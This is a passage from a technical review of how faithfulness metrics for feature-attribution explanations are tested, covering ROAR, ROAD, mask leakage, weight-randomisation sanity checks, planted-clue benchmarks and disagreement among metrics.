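2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five times over, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
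4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

If an attribution is good, removing the pixels it ranks highest and retraining the model should make accuracy fall quickly. An experiment tested 18 methods this way on three collections of photographs, which required 540 altered datasets. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals) all did worse than removing random pixels, though they had seemed to work when the model wasn't retrained. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute the attribution for many noisy copies of an image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares and VarGrad takes the variance.

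One objection to ROAR is that it measures the accuracy of new networks, while the explanation was about the original one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, they say, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carried the same information.

The second case can be serious. If every horse photograph carried the source tag that the horse classifier relied on, an accurate map would mark the tag. ROAR would remove the tag from all the images and train a new network, which would learn to recognise horses by their shape. Accuracy would stay high, so the accurate map would get a poor score. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset than a measurement of a particular model.

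Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has the same problem. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. All 16 shared a source of noise. They ranked the 12 uninformative features first, as the worst possible explanation. When they removed these features without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which they count as an error in the older test. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features.

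But the fitted linear model did use the other 12 features. They contain the shared noise, so the model can subtract them to cancel the noise in the informative four. For example, if x₁ is signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone, the model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. This model depends on x₂ even though x₂ alone contains no information about the signal. The fall in accuracy without retraining therefore at least partly reflected the original model's real dependence on the 12 features. The fall disappeared under ROAR because its new models learned to cancel the noise another way.

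A fall in accuracy after retraining isn't conclusive either. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two independent coin flips, x₁ and x₂, where the label is always x₁. Suppose a badly trained model relies on x₂. If an explanation correctly marks x₂, removing x₂ leaves x₁ in the data, and a retrained model is right every time. An explanation that always marks x₁, without looking at the model, lowers accuracy to 50% and gets the better ROAR score.

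To see whether this happens with real images, Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality, it can't add information about the model. Yet blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three amounts of removal. Replacing each value in a map with the largest value nearby improved the score in 74. The comparisons used average accuracies, and some of the differences were small.

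The likely explanation is the shape of the removed area. Song and colleagues removed half of the pixels from each image in a set of bird photographs, without using the model to choose them. Networks retrained on these images reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one random rectangle. Scattered pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours, while a rectangle can cover the whole bird. Shape alone may therefore explain some of the lead that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad had in the original ROAR experiments, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed more scattered pixels.

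### Masks that reveal the answer

Another weakness of retraining is that the new network can learn from where pixels are missing, as well as from the pixels that remain. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a task in which a network classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so the tester paints over it in grey. The retrained network can still classify every image correctly from the position of the grey patch, so ROAR scores the map as if it had found nothing important.

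They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let C be the class, M the mask (the record of which pixels the tester removed) and x′ the altered image. I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, meaning how many bits you learn about one from seeing the other:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels give about the class once the mask is known. The second is the information the mask gives by itself, and the third is the information the mask would add for someone who had already seen the altered image.

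In the left-or-right task, with both sides equally common, the class carries one bit of information. The mask reveals the class completely, so the first term is 0 and the second is 1. If the patch is visible, the altered image already reveals the mask, so the third term is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the tester could fill the gap undetectably, the image would reveal nothing and the third term would be 1. The total would then be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, as it should be for a map that found all the evidence.

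The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks, with no pixel colours, for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

The leak makes a good explanation look bad in that test, but it can also make a worthless one look excellent when the tester keeps the selected inputs instead of removing them. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined L2X, which trains two networks together. One selects a few pixels from an image, and the other predicts the label from those pixels alone. On handwritten digits, the second network was right 96% of the time when the first could select only one pixel.

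No single pixel contains enough information to identify a handwritten digit. The selector had recognised the digit itself and passed on the answer through its choice of position. For example, if ten pixels along the top edge were black in every image, the selector could pick the first for a 0, the second for a 1, and so on. The predictor would learn this code, and the colour of the chosen pixel wouldn't matter. The explanation would be a dot in an empty part of the picture, with a nearly perfect score for sufficiency.

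Jethani and colleagues proved that when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the choice of a single feature can always encode the label. Since these methods also penalise selecting more features, training favours this encoding over a faithful explanation.

A selector can also choose meaningful inputs but leave out an important one. Jethani and colleagues imagine predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. If a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, the best evidence is a heart scan; if it's normal, a chest X-ray is more useful. The selector can use the blood test to choose between the scan and the X-ray, then leave the test out of the explanation, because the predictor can infer its result from the choice.

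Ordinary attribution methods can also produce masks like this, even though they aren't trained to encode information. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) tested several methods on artificial tasks built from logical rules, where some inputs were irrelevant by design. On the more complicated tasks, the scores for the irrelevant inputs consistently carried information about the rest of the input. On simpler tasks, the scores from several methods, including integrated gradients, rarely did.

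### Filling gaps from neighbouring pixels

ROAD (remove and debias), which Rong and colleagues proposed as a replacement for ROAR, makes the gaps left by removed pixels less visible, so they should reveal less about the mask. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share an edge and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the edge-sharing neighbours have brightness 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves their equations together because they depend on each other. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the averaging.

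Rong and colleagues trained a detector to find the replaced pixels. It was almost never wrong when they had filled those pixels with a single colour, but it made many more mistakes with the new filling.

They also checked whether two versions of the test now agreed, one that removes the most important pixels first and one that removes the least important first. They ranked eight attribution methods under each version and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

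| Rankings compared | Single colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Because retraining now made little difference to the ranking, ROAD leaves it out. The test therefore measures the original model rather than a retrained one, which removes the main objection to ROAR. Evaluating one attribution method also took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

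Two versions of a test can agree and both be wrong if they share a bias. Song and colleagues found at least one shared bias, which favours blurred attribution maps. Blurring the maps improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, slightly more often than with ROAR. ROAD's filling may contribute to this, because averaging neighbours restores isolated pixels well but can't restore a large missing block.

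### Training on random masks

Codes and leaks arise because the scoring network learns from masks that the explanation produced. Jethani and colleagues avoid this with a check called EVAL-X, which uses random masks instead. They train a separate network to predict the label from images in which each feature has an even chance of being hidden, whatever the image shows. Mask positions then carry no information about the class, so the network has no code to learn. If an explanation consists of one black pixel at the top edge, EVAL-X receives only that pixel, and its prediction is no better than a guess.

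*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows a way around this check for text. Using nothing from the model except its predicted label, the researchers selected words by how strongly each was associated with that label in the data. With ten words per film review, EVAL-X recovered the label 83.7% of the time, which was above the cutoff, so the selections weren't flagged as a code. A word like "dreadful" is evidence of a bad review, so any competent evaluator will respond to it, whether or not the model under study used it. EVAL-X can catch codes made of meaningless inputs, but not a well-chosen guess about what the model might have relied on.

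In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) continue training a copy of the model on inputs with up to a fraction β of the elements removed at random, so that it learns to handle missing elements. The same copy serves for every attribution method, so ROAR's repeated retraining is unnecessary.

When they score an explanation, they make sure that the gaps are no larger than those in training. Suppose the explanation marks s elements out of N. Instead of removing them all, the tester removes a random fraction α⁺ of them:

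α⁺ = min( α, βN/s )

Here α is the fraction of the explanation's elements that the tester wants to remove. For an image of 1,000 pixels with β = 0.1, the copy has trained with at most 100 pixels missing. If α = 0.5 and the explanation marks 50 pixels, the tester removes 25. If it marks 400, half would be 200, so the cap reduces the fraction actually removed, α⁺, to 0.25 and the tester removes 100. The score is the copy's accuracy on intact inputs minus its average accuracy over such removals, and a higher score is better. For a companion score, the tester removes elements from outside the explanation, and a smaller drop in accuracy is better.

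To validate F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose correct order they knew. They took an existing attribution method and added increasing amounts of random noise to its output, so the correct order ran from the original to the noisiest version. They measured the Spearman correlation between this order and the one each metric produced, both for the overall score and at each explanation size. They report that F-Fidelity recovered the correct order more accurately than earlier metrics on images, time series and text. The plain removal score sometimes rated random explanations above ones that matched the known relevant inputs.

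This is stronger evidence than agreement between two versions of a test, because the correct order comes from outside the metric. But it depends on the starting method being reasonably faithful. If that method mostly marked irrelevant inputs, adding noise wouldn't necessarily make it worse. The validation also compares better and worse versions of one method. Researchers usually want to compare different methods, whose maps can differ in shape and concentration as well as accuracy.

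Partial removal can fail when features are redundant, as x₁ and x₂ are in the earlier three-feature model. If an explanation marks both and the tester removes a random half of the marked features, one always remains, so the score never falls. Fine-tuning still changes the model, since a network fine-tuned with missing inputs may have learned to rely on other evidence.

### Keeping the amount of text equal

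With language models, testers often remove a word by setting its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, to zero. No real word has an all-zero embedding, so the model again receives a strange input. A softer method removes words at random, using each word's attribution (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) as the probability of keeping it. The tester then measures how much the model's probabilities for the next word change. Soft-NS, a sufficiency score, is high when the kept words preserve those probabilities. Soft-NC, the corresponding comprehensiveness score, uses the attribution as the probability of removing each word and is high when the probabilities change a lot.

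Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, studied decoder-only models, which write text one piece at a time based on everything before it, and found a flaw in this test. An attribution with high numbers throughout keeps more words, so it preserves the model's output better whether or not it picked the right ones. On film reviews with the model Llama, random attributions kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132 for sufficiency, while integrated gradients kept 18 and scored 0.089. Of the seven other methods compared, only the researchers' own, Grad-ELLM, beat the random attributions, keeping 62 words and scoring 0.138.

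One correction raises every attribution to a power α, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a target π. For a four-word sentence, suppose one method gives attributions of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.25, and another gives 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.4. With π = 0.4, the second method needs no change. Taking square roots (α = ½) changes the first method's attributions to 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which also average 0.4. The words' ranking by attribution stays the same, and both methods now keep 1.6 words on average. The tester repeats this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculates the area under the resulting curve.

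The correction worked as intended for sufficiency. Averaged over five datasets, random attributions now scored lowest on both models tested. They scored 0.427 on one model, where the other methods scored between 0.459 and 0.505, and 0.365 on the other, where the other methods scored between 0.419 and 0.467. But in the example curves Huang and Chan present, most methods beat random attributions only when the test kept more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models needed the surrounding context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

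The comprehensiveness results were less convincing. On one model, random attributions scored highest of the nine methods on a set of short film-review sentences. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but on one of them its lead came from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 2.398. Without that dataset, it would have come fourth. Every method scored above 1.5 on those questions, and a score above 1 means that removing some of the words changed the model's output more than setting every word to zero did. Controlling the number of words makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it doesn't make the altered text more natural, as Huang and Chan acknowledge.

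## How can a metric be tested when the right explanation is unknown?

When an explanation gets a poor score, either the explanation or the metric could be at fault. Researchers test an explanation method by checking its output against something already known about the model. They can test a metric by giving it explanations of known quality and seeing whether it ranks the better ones higher. Zheng and colleagues did this by adding noise to an attribution method's output. Researchers rarely know which inputs drove an ordinary model's decision, so both kinds of test rely on special cases, such as explanations that must be bad or datasets with a planted clue.

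### A floor from random explanations

A random attribution contains no information about the model, so a useful metric should give it a poor score, and a useful method should score better. When a method doesn't, the results for other methods help show whether the method or the metric is at fault. In DeYoung and colleagues' fact-checking task, attention did about as well as random words while LIME did far better, so the problem was more likely attention than the metric. In Huang and Chan's uncorrected sufficiency test, almost every real method scored worse than random attributions, which suggested that the metric was at fault.

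Random explanations rarely score zero. If a region covers 40% of an image, a random map puts about 40% of its attribution there. The random explanations should also match the real ones in anything else that affects the score. Song and colleagues showed with bird photographs that the shape of the removed area affects it, so scattered random pixels are too weak a baseline for a method that marks whole objects.

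Beating random pixels is a weak test, because a map could pass it without using the model, for instance by always marking the object in the middle of the photograph.

### Scrambling the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a tool that marks sharp transitions in an image. An edge detector uses no classifier, yet its output looked strikingly like the maps from some attribution methods. The researchers therefore proposed testing whether a map depends on what the model has learned. The tester replaces the learned weights with random numbers, recomputes the map for the same image, and compares the two maps. If the map stays the same, it can't be explaining anything the model learned.

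They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages from the output back to the input. They also tested smaller networks that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. In another test on the smaller networks, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

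Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised, and it still marked most of the digit when the model had been trained on shuffled labels.

Integrated gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, gave mixed results, depending on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. For example, four pixels might have values (0, 0, 1, 1), where 0 is black. If the trained network's gradients are (3, −2, 1, −2), the attributions are (0, 0, 1, −2). If random weights produce gradients of (−1, 2, −2, 1), the attributions are (0, 0, −2, 1). The rank correlation between the two maps is −1 with the signs but 0.78 without them, because the black pixels then rank last in both. If positive and negative gradients are equally likely, the signed correlation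 averages 0 over many random draws, while the unsigned one is always 0.78 or 1.

Adebayo and colleagues saw the same split in Inception v3. The outline of a bird stayed visible in the maps after they randomised several blocks of layers, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Sundararajan and Taly argued that the signed comparison is the right one for integrated gradients, which passes the randomisation test when signs are kept.

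Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that the map is correct. A gradient map with its ranking reversed would depend on the weights just as much, but it would rank the least important pixels first.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that even a correct method could fail this test by giving similar maps for a trained and an untrained network. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so an untrained network may respond to the digit as well. They designed tasks where the two maps ought to differ. In one, they paired pictures from two groups of ImageNet classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the picture from the first group determined the label. They fine-tuned a network on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso,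 while an untrained network's maps highlighted both pictures.

Guided backpropagation therefore does depend on the weights in at least some tasks, although the evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores. Plain gradients behaved the same way, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak for choosing between methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that a method's result can vary greatly with the model and task.

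Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, found that the randomisation test and ablation give conflicting rankings of explanation methods. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 patches that each method ranked highest with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although they had done worse under randomisation. Several of the researchers helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, and blurring is only one possible replacement. But their other reasons for distrusting the randomisation ranking don't depend on the ablation result.

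One is that the usual similarity measure favours noise. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares two maps patch by patch and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

The attributions in the two patches have variances σ_A² and σ_B² and covariance σ_AB, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.05 and C is 0.001. Identical patches have a covariance of 0.05, so the factor is 1. Unrelated noise has a covariance of 0, so the factor is about 0.01. Since low similarity counts as a good result, a method that outputs fresh random noise would score almost perfectly. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain some of their success.

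Randomising the top layers also leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should have stayed similar.

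Strong signals from the lower layers tend to remain influential too. Suppose a neuron receives two groups with the same number of signals, and every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. A theorem in the paper implies that when random weights make the strong group's total contribution positive, the weak group's total equals or exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

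Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map changes at all, not to rank methods by how much it changes. Methods can pass this check easily. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation pass by comparing the attributions for all the classes and setting some pixels to zero. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two revised tests, one that uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise and one that avoids similarity measures.

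### Datasets with a planted answer

Unlike randomisation, planting a clue in the training data can reveal which inputs a model uses, provided that the model has no other way to get the right answer. In an early benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) found that some methods were more likely than others to credit unimportant features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, argue that this and similar benchmarks left the model other ways to get the right answer. In one dataset of dogs and birds, the background always matched the animal, and the benchmark counted only the background as a correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues verified that a model trained on this dataset could reach high accuracy using the animal alone, the background alone, or both.

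They address this by first weakening the original clues. In a two-class task, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. Without a planted clue, the best expected accuracy is the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5, the original picture carries no information about the label. They then alter part of the picture according to the new label, for example by adding a watermark to every picture in one class. If a model reliably exceeds the best accuracy expected without a planted clue, it must be using the alteration.

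The answer key has to include every place where an alteration could have appeared. Suppose pictures in one class have a watermark along the top edge and pictures in the other have one along the bottom. A model can recognise the second class by the lack of a watermark at the top, so a map that marks the empty top edge could be right.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell apart pairs of similar bird species, with r = 0.5 and one of five alterations: a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70% of the networks reached an accuracy above 95%. For those networks, they measured the share of the attribution inside the region F where alterations could appear:

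share = Σᵢ∈F |φᵢ| / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

The share should be close to 100%, but none of the five methods tested achieved this consistently. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered 40% of the picture, where a random map would score about 40%. The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the clue. SHAP also did better on conspicuous watermarks than on faint ones, although people most need help with the faint ones.

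When r is above 0.5, the original picture still has some value, and Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to work out how to divide the credit. Let M be the information in the altered region, O the information in the rest of the picture, and a(·) the expected accuracy with only the given information available. The credit for M is

v(M) = ½ [ a(M) − a(∅) + a(M ∪ O) − a(O) ]

For a nearly perfect classifier, a(M) and a(M ∪ O) are 1, a(∅) is 0.5, and a(O) is at most r, so v(M) is at least ½(1.5 − r). The total credit is 0.5, so M's share is at least 1.5 − r. With r = 0.7, for example, at least 80% of the credit belongs to the altered region. Many maps were inconsistent with this limit, and even SHAP followed the expected trend only for watermarks. Some mismatch is expected, however, because the calculation divides up accuracy over a whole dataset, while a map explains one output.

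They also tested text by giving beer reviews random labels, then changing every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network with attention reached an accuracy above 97%, but only 8.6% of its attention fell on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. Over eleven training runs, the articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention. By contrast, almost all the models that select words as a rationale and classify from those words alone found the articles nearly perfectly. But when the articles in only one half of each review matched the label, these models also selected some of the irrelevant articles from the other half.

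A watermark resembles some shortcuts that ordinary models have learned, such as the source tag in the horse photographs. But ordinary models usually combine many overlapping clues, while these networks had only one useful clue. Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to plant more realistic features. *AttributionLab* (2023), which builds entirely synthetic tests, acknowledges that they may look primitive next to real data but defends them as a controlled laboratory. Failures in such simple settings are more informative than successes, because a method that can't find the only useful clue is unlikely to do well when there are many. Finding a watermark doesn't show that a method could find a combination of shape and texture.

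The planted answer can also be uncertain, because a model may recognise a change in brightness only by comparing the altered region with the rest of the picture. A faithful map would then include pixels outside the region and could score below 100%. The linear model in Hooker and colleagues' data similarly used uninformative features to cancel noise. Watermarks are less ambiguous because a model can recognise them without using the rest of the picture.

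### Image mosaics

A metric can be tested without retraining the model by combining photographs of known classes into a mosaic. Arias-Duart and colleagues introduced the Focus score, which *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) re-examined. It uses a two-by-two grid with two photographs of the target class and two of other classes. The score is the fraction of positive attribution that falls on the target-class photographs, so a random map scores about 0.5. The test assumes that the evidence for a class lies mostly in the photographs of that class.

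Fresz and colleagues added scores that use negative attributions, which mark evidence against the target class. Suppose the target is "tabby cat", and a map's positive and negative attributions add up to +6 and −1 on the cat pictures and to +2 and −3 on the car pictures. The Focus score uses only the positive attributions, so it is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. Specificity, one of the added scores, is the negative share of the attribution on the car pictures, which is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6. B-cos, a type of network with built-in explanations, had high Focus scores but a specificity close to 0, because it produced hardly any negative attributions. No method did well on every score.

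One way to test the metric itself comes from psychology, where researchers measure whether different raters agree. Here, each mosaic serves as a rater and gives a ranking of the attribution methods. Krippendorff's α measures how well the rankings agree. It is 1 when they are all identical and about 0 when they are random. For the Focus score on a ResNet50 network, α was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on 10,000 mosaics drawn from all the ImageNet classes. On VGG11, a smaller network, α was always below 0.6.

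A metric can be consistent and still be wrong. A map that marks a single pixel gets a perfect Focus score on any mosaic where that pixel lies on a target-class photograph. The assumption about where the evidence lies can also fail. When Fresz and colleagues combined two similar breeds of mountain dog, both halves of the mosaic contained much the same evidence. A low score could come from a faithful map of a model that confuses the breeds, so they advise also considering the model's accuracy. Rao and colleagues avoid the problem in a related test by giving the classifier a separate output for each photograph, so it can't use evidence from the others.

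### Relations that explanations should satisfy

Software testers have a similar problem when they don't know a program's correct output. In metamorphic testing, they check whether its outputs for different inputs are related as they should be. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of an angle can still check that sin(x) equals sin(180° − x).

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, applied this idea to explanations. A Rashomon set is a group of models that are about equally accurate but may work in different ways. The researchers trained 85 models on California house prices and 85 on wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for housing and 27 for wine. They explained each model's predictions for 50 inputs using SHAP and LIME, then shifted feature values to check five relations:

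- Changing the top-ranked feature should move the prediction more than changing the lowest-ranked one.
- If two models have the same top feature, changing it should move both predictions in the same direction.
- If two models have different top features, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is.
- Changing a feature with almost no attribution should have no meaningful effect on the prediction or the explanation.
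- The effects of changing the top two features should be in the same ratio as their attributions.

| Violations | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top and lowest features | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Same top feature | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Different top features | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
| Features with almost no attribution | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
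| Ratio of effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

SHAP and LIME both did better than random attributions. Their average rank correlations with the effects of changing each feature were between 0.29 and 0.71, compared with about 0 for random attributions. Still, more than a quarter of the features they marked as irrelevant had an effect, and the sizes of their attributions were a poor guide to the sizes of the effects.

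For pairs of models with different top features, the results were close to those for random attributions. Spieker and colleagues suggest that such disagreements often come from the explainer and not from real differences between the models. But two correct explanations can violate this relation. Suppose one model's prediction moves by 5 when x₁ changes and by 4 when x₂ changes, while another's moves by 8 and 9. Their top features are x₁ and x₂, but the second model is more sensitive to both. (The paper's description of the score instead compares the two features within each model, and these two models would pass that version.)

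Correct attributions can also violate the ratio relation. In the earlier three-feature model, every Shapley value is 0.5, yet removing x₁ alone has no effect and removing x₃ lowers the score by 0.5. Spieker and colleagues therefore treat a violation as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the explainer failed. They also acknowledge that shifting one feature at a time can create out-of-distribution inputs.

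With LIME, the 27 wine models almost always had the same top feature. One feature may really dominate, or LIME may fail to show differences between the models, and the experiment doesn't establish which. An explainer that always gave the same top feature, whatever the model, could never violate the relation about different top features, because that relation would never apply.

### Overlap with a region that people marked

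A planted region can serve as an answer key because the experimenter arranges the data so that an accurate model must use that region. When an expert outlines a tumour on a scan, the model doesn't have to use the outlined area. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, compared overlap scores with ablation scores on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. The networks had to identify which of three tumour types each scan showed.

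Explanation regularisation adds a term to the training objective that encourages explanations with some desired property. Here, the added term encouraged Grad-CAM maps to follow changes to the image, so that flipping a scan would flip its map. The training didn't use the tumour outlines. The researchers trained ordinary and regularised networks on five different splits of the patients, and averaged the results:

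| Measure | Ordinary training | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Maps whose highest point lies in the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of attribution in the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both overlap measures improved for all three tumour types. The insertion score also improved, but the deletion score got worse and the region-removal score stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the typical variation between splits, and the study used one dataset and one random seed. The results therefore don't rule out a gain in faithfulness. An improvement in all three ablation scores would also have been hard to interpret, because Edin and colleagues showed that such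 scores can differ between models whose explanations are equally good.

The overlap score compares a map with an outline, without testing how the model responds to anything. These networks may have used other parts of the scan. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that information outside the tumour, including anatomy and the way people chose the slices, is enough to predict the tumour type in this dataset. For pituitary tumours, both kinds of network were more than 94% accurate, but the highest point of the map fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. Either the maps were poor or the networks were using information outside the tumour, and the overlap score can't show which.

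Asking people which explanation they prefer has the same limitation. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations for pictures of animals. They gave 1,045 points to the method ProtoPNet, 763 to ACE and 643 to RISE. Their choices were strongly correlated with some of the features they expected to matter, such as the stripes on tigers and zebras, but the survey didn't test whether the network had used the stripes.

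## Why do faithfulness metrics disagree, and how can one be chosen?

Different explanation methods often give conflicting accounts of the same prediction, and *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* concluded that people need principled metrics to choose between them. But the metrics conflict too, so switching metrics can change which explanation appears more faithful.

### How large the disagreement is

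In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) assessed faithfulness metrics with methods psychologists use to assess questionnaires. A reliable metric gives consistent results, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. An unreliable metric can't be valid, so researchers can rule out some metrics without knowing the correct explanation.

They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and explained its output for all 10,000 test images using four attribution methods and an edge detector. They scored the maps in three ways. One was AOPC with the most important pixels removed first, where higher is better. Another was AOPC with the least important pixels removed first, where lower is better. The third was the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the change in the output when only that pixel is replaced. For each method, they then checked whether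 two metrics gave high scores to the same images:

| Scores compared | Range of Spearman correlations |
|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation and most-important-first AOPC | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| Single-pixel correlation and least-important-first AOPC | −0.22 to −0.09 |
| Most-important-first and least-important-first AOPC | 0.11 to 0.77 |
| Most-important-first AOPC with two replacement values | 0.57 to 0.77 |

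A low score is good on least-important-first AOPC, so if these are correlations between raw scores, 0.77 means that images with good scores on one version of AOPC tended to have bad scores on the other. That could happen simply because some images lose their class easily, whichever pixels the tester removes.

The rankings of methods also conflicted. When the replacement value was the average colour, gradient × input ranked first on most-important-first AOPC and last on least-important-first AOPC. The edge detector, which doesn't use the network, was among the best on least-important-first AOPC. It can do well there because it gives low values to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those areas with another plain colour removes little information.

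Tomsett and colleagues also treated each image as a rater of the attribution methods, as Fresz and colleagues later did with mosaics. Krippendorff's α, which measures agreement among raters, never rose above 0.48, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. So a method's average score over a dataset was a poor guide to whether it would produce a better map than another method for a new image. Tomsett and colleagues used only one network and one dataset, and they present the results as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

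Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, extended the comparison to 14 metrics and eight datasets and also concluded that the metrics measure different properties. They point out that some metrics test only part of an attribution. Removing the most important pixels tests the top of the ranking and removing the least important tests the bottom, while infidelity and sensitivity-n test all the attribution values. A map can rank the most important pixels correctly and the least important ones incorrectly, so some of these conflicts are expected.

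In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues looked for metrics so similar that researchers could drop one. They scored nine attribution methods and three dummy maps on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 photographs, then compared the metrics' rankings using Kendall's coefficient. Two metrics of a map's simplicity agreed almost perfectly, with coefficients between 0.94 and 1. No pair of the six faithfulness metrics had a statistically significant correlation on every network and dataset. The closest pair reached 0.82 and 0.73 on the two ImageNet networks. This doesn't show that the faithfulness metrics were unrelated, because a moderate correlation can easily miss significance with only 12 maps to rank. But one pair had a coefficient of −0.67 when the metrics replaced pixels with white, so they ranked most pairs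 of maps in opposite orders.

The dummy maps were random values, the output of an edge detector, and a bright spot in the centre of the image. No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three poorly. The central spot might rank well because photographers tend to put objects in the middle, but that doesn't explain why two of the metrics also ranked random maps well on ResNet-50.

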